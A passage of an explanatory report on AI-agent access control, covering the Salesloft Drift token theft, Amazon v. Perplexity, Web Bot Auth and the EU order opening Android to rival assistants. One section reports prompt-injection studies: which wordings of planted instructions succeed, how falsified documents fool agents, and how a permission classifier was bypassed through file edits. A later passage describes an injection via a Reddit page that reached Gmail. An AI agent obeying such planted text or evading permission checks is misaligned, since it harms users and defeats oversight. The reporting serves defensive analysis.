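Finally, a gateway can hold the credentials and attach them to calls as they pass through, so that a hijacked agent has none to leak. Tallam describes a healthcare deployment by Maiti that ran nine agents for 90 days with a credential proxy of this kind and a list of permitted outside addresses. Automated security testing still found four high-severity problems. Keeping many credentials in one place also makes the gateway worth attacking.

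### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift access each client company's Salesforce account, where the company stores its customer records. Between March and June 2025, attackers got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub, according to SecurityWeek. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. When Salesloft disclosed this, it did not explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account, CyberScoop reported.

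From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers also took tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025). They read email in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

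*Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025), by the security vendor SlashID, reports that the Drift integration could read all of a customer's accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, and could create and edit cases and contacts. Drift needed some of this access to record new leads, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, judged the access overall to be "far beyond chatbot needs". SlashID partly blames platforms, whose permission scopes are often too coarse for an app to request less.

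Access to support cases was especially harmful because people paste passwords and keys into them. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reported that the attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. This single decision closed that route for every customer, including those that had noticed nothing, which is an advantage of central control. But it came 12 days after the theft began, and Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August. On 28 August, Google cut Drift's connection to Workspace, and Salesforce blocked Drift from its own platform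 and from Slack. These measures could not recover the passwords and keys in the stolen text, so each victim had to find and replace its own.

A gateway for employees' agents would probably not have helped, because Drift's tokens gave direct access to Salesforce. Parecki and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications is invisible to the identity provider. If the victims had brokered Drift's access through their identity providers, they would at least have had a record of the connection and a way to refuse new tokens.

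Okta avoided the theft, although it was a Drift customer and the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a setting that made Salesforce reject calls from unapproved network addresses. CyberScoop found that many companies skip this precaution because it takes laborious manual work and needs input from every vendor, and Okta adds that many services do not offer it. The customer can choose which addresses to approve, but the platform has to enforce the restriction. Okta also recommends tying each token to the client's key, as MCP's maintainers plan to do. Neither measure would reliably stop a thief who controls the vendor's servers and makes the calls from there.

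Companies were slow to learn this lesson. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that in October 2025 attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

### How often injected agents get past the checks

A hijacked agent is harder to detect than someone using stolen credentials, because it calls from the expected address with its own token and key. The risk of damage depends on how often the model follows the attacker's instructions and on what the checks outside the model allow.

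*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested agents that could delete files under permissive and strict instructions. In the permissive setup, a record in the agent's memory told it to preserve certain files, but its standing instructions did not forbid deletion. Across many attack wordings that did not name the protected directory, the agents made harmful calls 12.9% of the time on average. One wording that did name it succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time. With new attack prompts and instructions that allowed only reading and explicitly banned deletion, the rate fell to 1.76%. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts could still expect about 18 harmful calls.

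The researchers then put the limit outside the model, in fixed checks that compared each call with the scope of the agent's token. In 1,350 trials, no agent deleted a file outside its scope. The researchers describe this result as a functional test, not an attack success rate. It is good evidence that the checks worked as intended, but it doesn't show that the scopes were narrow enough or that the models had become harder to fool.

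Warnings in the prompt are a poor substitute for such checks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to summarise documents containing a planted tool call. An instruction claiming that the document's owner required the call worked 50% of the time, while one presented as an urgent system notice worked 4% of the time. Warning the model reduced the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed only from 99.8% to 99.5%. The absolute rates may not carry over to frontier models, which are far more capable. The effect of repetition applies more widely, since an attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

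Checks that depend on a model's judgment can also fail. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached its classifier because the agent made them by editing files. Tallam contrasts this with a design by Palumbo and colleagues that enforces fixed rules outside the model. The design raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations under enforcement.

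Even a perfect permission check would miss some attacks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in source documents that models used for industrial paperwork, such as customs classifications and quality-control reports. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. Attacks that falsified the content succeeded most often, at 74% to 97% depending on the task. A gateway monitoring such an agent would detect it saving a permitted document in a permitted place. To catch a false figure, a person or another program would have to compare the document with a source that the attacker had not altered.

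### Who the customer depends on

Few companies will write their own identity provider or gateway, so a customer-run broker is usually a vendor's product that the customer configures. The vendors have a stake in how much passes through it. Okta was the only identity provider that supported MCP's extension at launch. One of the draft standard's three authors works for Okta and another for Ping Identity, which also sells identity services. Okta's advice after the Drift theft was sound, but it also promoted Okta's products. But the draft is public, so other providers can adopt it.

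AI companies can also take on part of the identity provider's role. Anthropic tells developers of MCP servers that the signed assertion may be issued by the customer's identity provider "or by Claude". When Claude issues it, Anthropic both supplies the agent and vouches for the person using it. That may suit a small firm with no identity provider, but it removes an independent check.

Concentration is the more serious problem. Anyone who can sign ID-JAGs for an identity provider can request access as any employee, at every service that trusts that provider. If one vendor signs for thousands of employers, a breach of that vendor could reach much further than Drift's did. Krebs on Security cites Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack as saying that attackers already exploit centralised identity platforms to move between systems, often undetected because they use only access the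 user already has. The extension limits the exposure somewhat, because each service still decides whether to issue an access token. A company loses that protection if its gateway stores the tokens for all its services. A company that uses such a gateway should keep the tokens short-lived, tie them to the gateway's own key, and be able to shut the gateway out without the vendor's help.

Ana has none of this at home. The MCP documentation calls individual consent "ideal" for consumers because it lets them control who sees their data, but individual consent also leaves Ana to judge every request alone. Parecki and colleagues note that the pattern behind the extension can also arise in consumer and platform identity. Ana's identity provider would then probably be the large company whose account she uses to sign in elsewhere, and that company may sell its own assistant. Her employer can replace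 an identity provider that treats its agents unfairly, but to do the same, Ana would have to move her email, her calendar and every account that depends on them.

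## Amazon v. Perplexity and the website as gatekeeper

At home, Ana can also bypass the broker. Some browsers now include an AI assistant that uses web pages as she would, so it can shop in her Amazon account without an API, a token or Amazon's agreement. The AI company Perplexity makes one of these browsers, Comet, and Amazon sued to keep Comet's assistant out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the resulting decision the first federal appeals ruling on how American anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

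### How Comet shops

Suppose Ana, already logged in to Amazon, asks Comet to reorder her usual coffee:

1. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with her request, to Perplexity's servers, where the AI model runs.
2. The model chooses the next step, such as typing a search or pressing a button, and the servers send that instruction back to her browser.
3. The assistant carries out the instruction on the page. Her browser then contacts Amazon exactly as it would if she had clicked, using the cookies that keep her logged in.
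4. Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the assistant has placed the order.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. They may not even receive Ana's password or cookies, because the browser itself can hold those and send them to Amazon, according to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary by a former Mozilla engineer.

Amazon therefore sees a logged-in customer on her own computer. It could look for clicks that come too fast or too evenly, but some people click that way too. The simplest clue would be the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to each site. Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome, which Amazon calls a false identity in its complaint. Educated Guesswork replies that the browsers Brave and Vivaldi often send Chrome's string too, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't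 recognise. That is a fair defence of the string, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity declined to signal when the assistant was active, as Amazon wanted.

The assistant can do anything in Ana's account that she can, including changing the delivery address, and Amazon's records will show Ana doing it. She has no way to give it less access. Amazon has an API for affiliates, the sites that earn commission by sending it customers, but the API's terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app. Educated Guesswork reports no known rival storefront through which people can buy from Amazon.

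### From the complaint to the appeal

Amazon first asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, then resumed sending them in when it released Comet, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Amazon tried technical blocks, which failed. In September 2025 it raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive. It sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, according to the legal-technology company HaystackID, and sued on 4 November.

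On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended it the following week (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and vacated it on 4 August.

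On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case continues in the district court.

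### Whose permission counts, and who "accesses" the computer

Both courts applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim can sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Amazon had to show that it would probably win on these points and that it would suffer harm money could not repair if Comet kept accessing its online store.

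| Question | District court | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, through its agent | The user, with the assistant as a tool |
| Whose permission counts? | Amazon's, even if the customer has agreed | Not decided, because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything |
| Would Amazon suffer irreparable harm? | Probably | The evidence was weak |
| Which side did the public interest favour? | Amazon | Perplexity |

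Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a service that acted in people's Facebook accounts with their consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' consent was not enough. Judge Chesney likewise reasoned that a customer could not authorise Perplexity to enter Amazon's computers.

The appeals judges first asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all. They read "access" as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person, so the assistant, being a tool, could not be the one that entered. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages only with Ana's browser, so the judges concluded that Ana was the one who had entered. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Power Ventures court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook, so the new ruling did not have to contradict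 the old one.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, customers who used Comet might have helped commit it, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this.

Amazon's lawyer had a good argument against this reading. He told the judges that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be the only one doing it. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that ran entirely on Ana's computer, and Amazon would still object. But the commentary also points out that a browser maker could send instructions to Ana's browser without her asking, and the traffic would still come from her machine. The route a message takes is therefore a poor guide to who is in control.

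The test is easy to apply, though, and companies will design their products to pass it. Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use, which reduces the developers' legal risk but doesn't make Ana any safer.

### What a site can still do

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling concerns "access" under two statutes, based on the evidence available early in the case. A court might rule differently on an agent whose maker controls it more closely, or whose maker's servers contact the site directly. Many agents run in their makers' data centres, so the ruling gives those makers little assurance.

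Amazon's most obvious remaining recourse is contract law. A footnote in the opinion preserves the company's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In an earlier case, LinkedIn succeeded with a contract claim against the data company hiQ, even though the Ninth Circuit had ruled that collecting LinkedIn's public pages was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray recount.

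Amazon's contract claim looks harder to make than LinkedIn's. hiQ itself broke LinkedIn's agreement, but the people who agreed to Amazon's terms and then sent Comet to the store are mostly Amazon's own customers. Amazon could sue them or close their accounts, but that would punish people for buying things. It could instead try to hold Perplexity responsible for the customers' breach, or argue that the assistant interferes with its property. The appeals court left such claims open. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments in McCarthy's post that site owners need some legal power to exclude attackers but will claim more of it than they should have.

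A site can also restrict agents without a court's approval, using technical means such as stricter logins, request limits, and software that detects automated behaviour. Amazon used such means in September 2026 against Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, and on 20 September people who sent Muse to the store began to see a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

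### Amazon's reasons, and Perplexity's

Amazon has a real security concern. An assistant that shops in Ana's account also reads text by strangers, and a seller could hide instructions for it in a product photo. The instructions could also come from other sites. Brave showed that when a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, an attacker who had planted text there could take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. An attacker with that much control could order goods in Ana's name or post false reviews, and Amazon would have to deal with the fraud.

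Educated Guesswork argues that this is no worse than an ordinary browser flaw that lets an attacker take control, and asks whether Amazon also pursues browser makers that are slow to fix such flaws. The comparison understates the problem, because ordinary flaws are valuable and software makers can repair them, while planting a sentence costs almost nothing and nobody has a complete defence against it. Still, Amazon had to prove harm, and the Ninth Circuit found its evidence of cyber-risk limited. Amazon's other evidence was that Comet might not pick the best price or product, and the judges thought customers would blame Comet for that.

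Amazon's advertising business gives it a second reason to object. Sellers pay to appear high in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. SiliconANGLE put the revenue at stake in the tens of billions of dollars. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

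Amazon has its own AI shopping tools. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default, replacing an earlier assistant, Rufus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It has also tested "Buy for Me", an agent that completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

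Whether this is self-preferencing depends on how Amazon's own assistants compare with outside agents. An Amazon assistant that summarises reviews also reads strangers' text, but Amazon can limit what the assistant does afterwards, and the assistant has no reason to open Ana's Gmail. That difference would justify extra conditions for outside agents, such as requiring Ana's confirmation before each payment, but it would not obviously justify keeping all of them out of her account. Amazon's spokesperson said of Muse that shopping applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". By that standard, every retailer should be able to refuse Amazon's Buy for Me.

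Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable on its own. A shop needs to know whether a person or a program placed an order so that it can investigate fraud or stop a program that has started buying in a loop. But Amazon also banned agents from customers' accounts, so an agent that identified itself would have been easier to block. This gave Perplexity a strong incentive to hide its agent, as it would any company in its position. A rule that agents must identify themselves will work much better if agents that obey it are still allowed into customers' accounts.

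Publishers and civil-liberties groups saw a wider principle at stake. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for publishers, supported Amazon. Mozilla joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. A lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had also backed Perplexity, called the ruling "a win for user control". Perplexity's supporters worried that Amazon's theory does not depend on AI, so a site could ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of any browser that contained one.

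Users can have complaints against the browser maker too. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that a class action filed against Perplexity in November concerns whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works as it should. Comet may represent Ana at Amazon, but Perplexity sees much of what she does in it, and she has to trust the browser's settings.

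### Signed requests and the list of recognised agents

A user-agent string is only text, so any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that engineers are developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces it with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator makes a pair of keys. It keeps the private one, which creates signatures, and publishes the public one, which can check them but cannot create them. A visit then works like this:

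1. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires, and the request says where to find the public key.
2. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key from the operator's web address.
3. It checks that the signature matches the request, names this site and has not expired. An impostor without the private key fails at this step, and so does anyone who copies the signature for use on another site.
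4. It looks up the operator and decides whether to let the agent in.

The first three steps are mathematical, so anyone who runs them gets the same answer. They show that a request came from whoever controls a certain web address, but not that the agent is safe, that Ana sent it, or that it is following her instructions. An honest new developer and a careful fraudster can both produce valid signatures, so the fourth step needs a list.

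Cloudflare, which filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, keeps the best-known directory of bots and agents. It has long listed "verified bots", and in August 2025 it added a category for "signed agents", which act at a user's direction and sign their requests. Operators apply, and Cloudflare decides under its own policy whether to list them. Its customers can write their own rules, but a small shop has little reason to research dozens of agents and will probably accept the default. An agent that Cloudflare doesn't list may then face extra checks or refusals at thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of it.

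This lets Cloudflare use the list to control access to sites, few of which it owns. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity from its verified bots, accusing the company of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to reach sites that had refused them. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Cloudflare had investigated the case, judged it and imposed the penalty itself. It also has a commercial interest in how sites treat agents, because it sells tools for building them and a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access.

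Cloudflare still has less reason than Amazon to favour one shopping assistant over another, and the standard allows other lists, so a site could consult several or keep its own. But the standard doesn't require whoever keeps a list to give reasons for leaving an agent off or to hear an appeal.

Signatures also suit some agents better than others. An agent in its maker's data centre can keep a private key secret, but a browser on Ana's computer cannot safely hold a key that every copy shares, because one user could extract it and sign anything. Perplexity could sign each request on its own servers or issue a key to each copy, but either would take more work. The agents that contact sites directly from their maker's data centre can therefore identify themselves most easily, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects them least.

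### Can a site still insist on a broker?

If agents can use any page that people use, a compulsory broker may be impossible to enforce. Marro and Torr (2025) make a similar argument in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. Dominant platforms have little reason to offer open APIs, which would help their users leave. But an agent can read pages made for people and translate between data formats, so it can connect two services without either one's cooperation. Marro and Torr expect this to make interoperability so easy that platforms cannot prevent it, but acknowledge that it brings new security risks.

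Comet's record partly supports them. Amazon, one of the world's largest technology companies, could not keep a startup's assistant out of its store by technical means, and then failed to do so with an anti-hacking law. A robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors where they may not go, is a weaker barrier still. Amazon added OpenAI's agents to its file in November 2025, but the file is not legally binding and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

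Muse, Meta's assistant, is evidence that a website can detect an agent that does not identify itself. Amazon says Muse did not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon recognised it well enough to show Muse's users a notice. Meta may find a way round Amazon's block, and Amazon may then improve it. A site can still make an agent unattractive without stopping every visit, because a shopping assistant that works only on some days is of limited use.

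How far a site will go to stop agents depends on what its honest customers will tolerate. Amazon makes money when buying is easy, and every extra check for agents will annoy some human shoppers. A bank's customers already expect to confirm a payment on a second device, which stops an agent that controls only the browser. So agents that work through the screen put much more pressure on shops than on banks.

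Sites can also sue the maker of an agent. This works best against identifiable companies, such as Perplexity and Meta, and poorly against free software that people run on their own computers with a downloaded model, because there may be nobody to sue. A campaign to exclude agents could therefore remove those whose makers are accountable for their mistakes while leaving unaccountable ones in use.

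Attestation is a technique in which the user's device certifies to a site that it is running approved, unmodified software, and the site blocks everything else. Google proposed a version for the web in 2023, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it after objections that sites could use it to dictate which browser people run. With attestation, a site could enforce the use of a broker quite well. But the power to admit agents would shift from the site to whoever approves the software, probably the maker of the browser or operating system. On phones, that company can already restrict which apps may control the screen.

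The claim that agents make brokers unenforceable is therefore too strong. Agents make exclusion expensive and unreliable, but no law yet gives users a general right to send an agent in their place. Even if the claim were true, Ana would not gain much security, because an agent that gets in by posing as her still has all her permissions, and Amazon cannot cut it off without locking her out. She would be safer if Amazon let an identified agent place one order, up to a price she had set. That kind of permission would also give agents' makers a reason to stop disguising them as users. PYMNTS reported that Amazon had signalled it might work with outside agents in future.

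## Android, where a regulator sets the rules and the platform admits rivals

The company behind a phone's operating system can control an agent much more tightly than a website can. A website like Amazon has to guess whether a person or a program is clicking, while Google, which develops Android, can decide which apps may read the screen, operate other apps or run in the background. Google also makes an AI assistant, Gemini, and it kept the most useful of these abilities for its own services. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to give rival assistants access to them.

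The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' products free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own products use. The gatekeeper may protect the integrity of its system only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

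The article doesn't list features, so the Commission can open a "specification proceeding" to spell out what a particular gatekeeper must do. It opened this one, case DMA.100220, on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. The European Commission (2026) took comments on the draft and promised a binding decision within six months of opening the case. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says such a proceeding carries no fines because it clarifies a duty without judging whether the gatekeeper has broken it. Other DMA investigations can lead to fines. A week later, the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced penalties for favouring Google's own services in search results and for restricting how businesses on Google Play direct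 customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

### What Gemini could do and its rivals could not

Ana can already install rival assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude on an Android phone, but asking one to move her Thursday meeting would be harder. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses the Commission's preliminary findings to describe the obstacles.

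Ana could not call up the assistant by holding down the home button, because that gesture opened Google's own tools and showed them what was on her screen. She also could not wake it by voice while the phone was idle, because Google did not let other companies use the dedicated chip that listens continuously for "Hey Google". To find her appointment quickly, the assistant would need AppSearch, which gives central access to data that apps keep on the phone. Google let only the default assistant use AppSearch, so Ana would first have to replace Gemini as the default. To email Ben, the assistant would need either App Functions, which lets one app trigger a defined task in another, or Computer Control, which operates an app as a person would. Google reserved both for its own services.

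Scott Morton argues for acting before one company wins. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. Like Moure and colleagues, Scott Morton thinks an early lead in users could reinforce itself. Google's search business illustrates the concern. In 2024, an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement. Scott Morton thinks more than a decade of enforcement on two continents did little to restore competition.

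Scott Morton concedes that assistants face more competition today than search engines did then. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, say in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. But they add that these apps run in sandboxes, which keep each app apart from the others. The figure is therefore evidence that rivals can compete as chatbots, but not much evidence about whether they could compete at running Ana's errands.

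### The eleven features and the terms of access

Google must open 11 features. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts them by what an assistant needs: a way for the user to start it, knowledge of what the user is doing, the ability to act, and computing resources.

| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Appear over whatever is on the screen | No |
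| Always-on hotword | Respond to its own wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to app data | Search, in one place, the data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Follow the user's situation and offer help unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Ask another app to do a defined task, such as sending a message | Yes |
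| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone as well as Google's services can | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

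Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, says that twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft remain. The other seems to be access to Google's own apps, which the draft listed separately and the Commission now places under structured integration.

That access matters to Ana because her mail provider could otherwise refuse the assistant. Gmail and Calendar are among the eight apps that Google must make available to rival assistants in this way. On an Android phone in the EU, Google will be legally required to admit the assistant if it qualifies.

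Other companies have no such duty. Structured integration covers only the tasks an app's developer chooses to offer, so Amazon could decline to let outside assistants place orders. An assistant might still use Amazon's app through screen automation, and Amazon would then have much the same problem it had with Comet. Screen automation is also harder to limit than a defined task such as "send a message", because an assistant with its own window can press any button in the app.

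Google has to make all this as effective for rivals as it is for its own services. It may not put access behind cumbersome settings, add friction for the user, or require an assistant to be the default first. Scott Morton explains that platforms have defeated earlier remedies with repeated warnings and permission screens, so the draft covered even the design and number of consent requests. This rule would prohibit a provider from warning Ana only about rivals' assistants.

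Google also has to document the features, let developers test them, and give rivals any new functionality when its own services get it. These duties also cover Android phones made by other companies, and Google can't pass the work on to those companies. Access is free, so Google can't use a fee to make a rival's assistant more expensive than Gemini.

### How an assistant gets certified

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. The Commission describes this as exceptional and allows no further commercial conditions. Together, its account and the passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes from the measures give this sequence:

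1. By 1 February 2027 Google publishes draft conditions, on which other companies and the Commission can comment. It publishes the final ones by 1 May.
2. From 1 May a developer can apply for certification, either to Google or to a trusted certification authority, an outside body that Google has approved.
3. Whoever receives the application has four weeks to decide whether the assistant meets the conditions.
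4. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Google has to open the features in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let a phone listen for several assistants' wake words at once.
5. Ana installs the assistant and consents to its use of each feature.
6. Google can temporarily suspend the assistant from the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause users serious and immediate harm. It can also revoke a certification. Developers can appeal to a body that Google appoints.

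Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, describes two provisions that limit Google's control. Google's own services must meet the same conditions as rivals, and users can opt out of certification for a particular assistant on their own phone. The first provision discourages Google from setting impossibly strict conditions, because Gemini would fail them too. It protects rivals less well against conditions modelled on how Gemini already works, since Google would meet those without extra work and a rival would need to do a good deal.

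The five jobs of the mediation layer end up with these holders:

| Job | Who does it on Android in the EU |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The Commission, for the features and terms of access; Google, for the detailed conditions of certification |
| Admitting agents | Google or a certifier it has approved, for the five restricted features; the other six need no certification |
| Issuing permissions | Android, once the user consents; for some features the other app's developer must also agree |
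| Enforcing them on each action | Android, which Google develops and phone manufacturers adapt |
| Hearing appeals | A body that Google appoints |

The last row is surprising because neither the regulator, which writes the rules, nor a court hears the appeals. A rejected developer could complain to the Commission, which will monitor Google's implementation, particularly during the first two years. But an investigation of Google could take far longer than four weeks, and a small company may not survive the wait.

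### How much discretion Google gets back

Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission has given back much of the power it meant to take away. The five restricted features are nearly the same as those that let an assistant perceive and act. Without certification, Ana's assistant could appear when she called its name but could not use structured integration to write to Ben.

The conditions are also vague. Google may ask whether an assistant has "advanced reasoning capabilities" and whether its developer has "adequately hardened" it against the main risks of agents. These conditions are harder to check than a scope or an API. The measures also don't specify how strong the "consistent body of evidence" for suspension must be. Wolters Kluwer compares the suspension power to Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, which have a record of false alarms.

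The Commission had refused a gatekeeper this kind of discretion sixteen months earlier. In March 2025 it specified how Apple must open iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* notes a companion decision on how Apple must handle developers' requests for access. According to the passages quoted in *Keeping the Gate*, the Commission held that Apple could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It found that EU legislators had considered and rejected security and data protection as grounds for restricting access, leaving only system integrity. It also held that a gatekeeper cannot exclude others because it doesn't trust them, since trust is "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control".

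The Android decision is hard to reconcile with this. It lists privacy and security as grounds for restricting access, and it lets Google ask whether a developer keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems, which is partly a judgment about trust. Wolters Kluwer thinks the difference is most likely because the Commission regards agents as a different kind of risk from physical devices.

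If so, the Commission has a good reason. A stranger's calendar invitation can hijack even an assistant from an honest, competent developer, which it cannot do to a pair of headphones, so it makes sense to test assistants before they get access to Ana's messages. Screening was also not entirely new in July, since Scott Morton found that the April draft already let Google apply eligibility criteria. But the risk does not explain why a company that sells a competing assistant should approve the certifiers and appoint the body that hears appeals. The Commission could have made those appointments itself without lowering the security standard.

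The criticism also concerns supervision. The draft often required Google to provide a particular API, which outsiders can call and test. For several features, the final measures require only a result. For example, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which developers could register a wake word, while the final text requires the "ability" to register one. Wolters Kluwer expects the Commission to need much more behavioural testing to establish whether a rival gets what Gemini gets. That is probably true, but the duty of equal effectiveness would have required some testing under either wording, because a documented API can be slower or less complete than the one Google uses itself.

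The cut in published reports looks more damaging. Under the draft, Google would have supplied public versions of all its compliance reports, including monthly ones. Now it must do so only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for public versions of the others. Wolters Kluwer draws on a distinction in political science between "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders spot problems and complain, and "police patrols", in which the regulator looks for problems itself. Rival developers are well placed to spot problems because they use the features every day and lose customers when those features fail. They can complain much earlier if they can see what Google says it has built.

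Wolters Kluwer also did not have the Commission's reasoning. By 22 July the Commission had issued 32 pages of measures, but not the full decision explaining them. It has promised to publish a non-confidential version of that decision.

### The security objections

Google thinks the Commission has left it too little control. In its first response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google said that phone manufacturers help vet assistants today and that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without that safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman expanded on this argument in an August post, which 12 outside security experts co-signed. Several signatories work for companies that test or certify products, which gives them relevant expertise and perhaps also an interest in how much certification the EU requires.

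The post's specific objections are stronger than the fraud figures it cites, which include $442 billion lost to scams in one year. Those figures cover scams in general, so they are weak evidence of how much danger opening Android to assistants would add.

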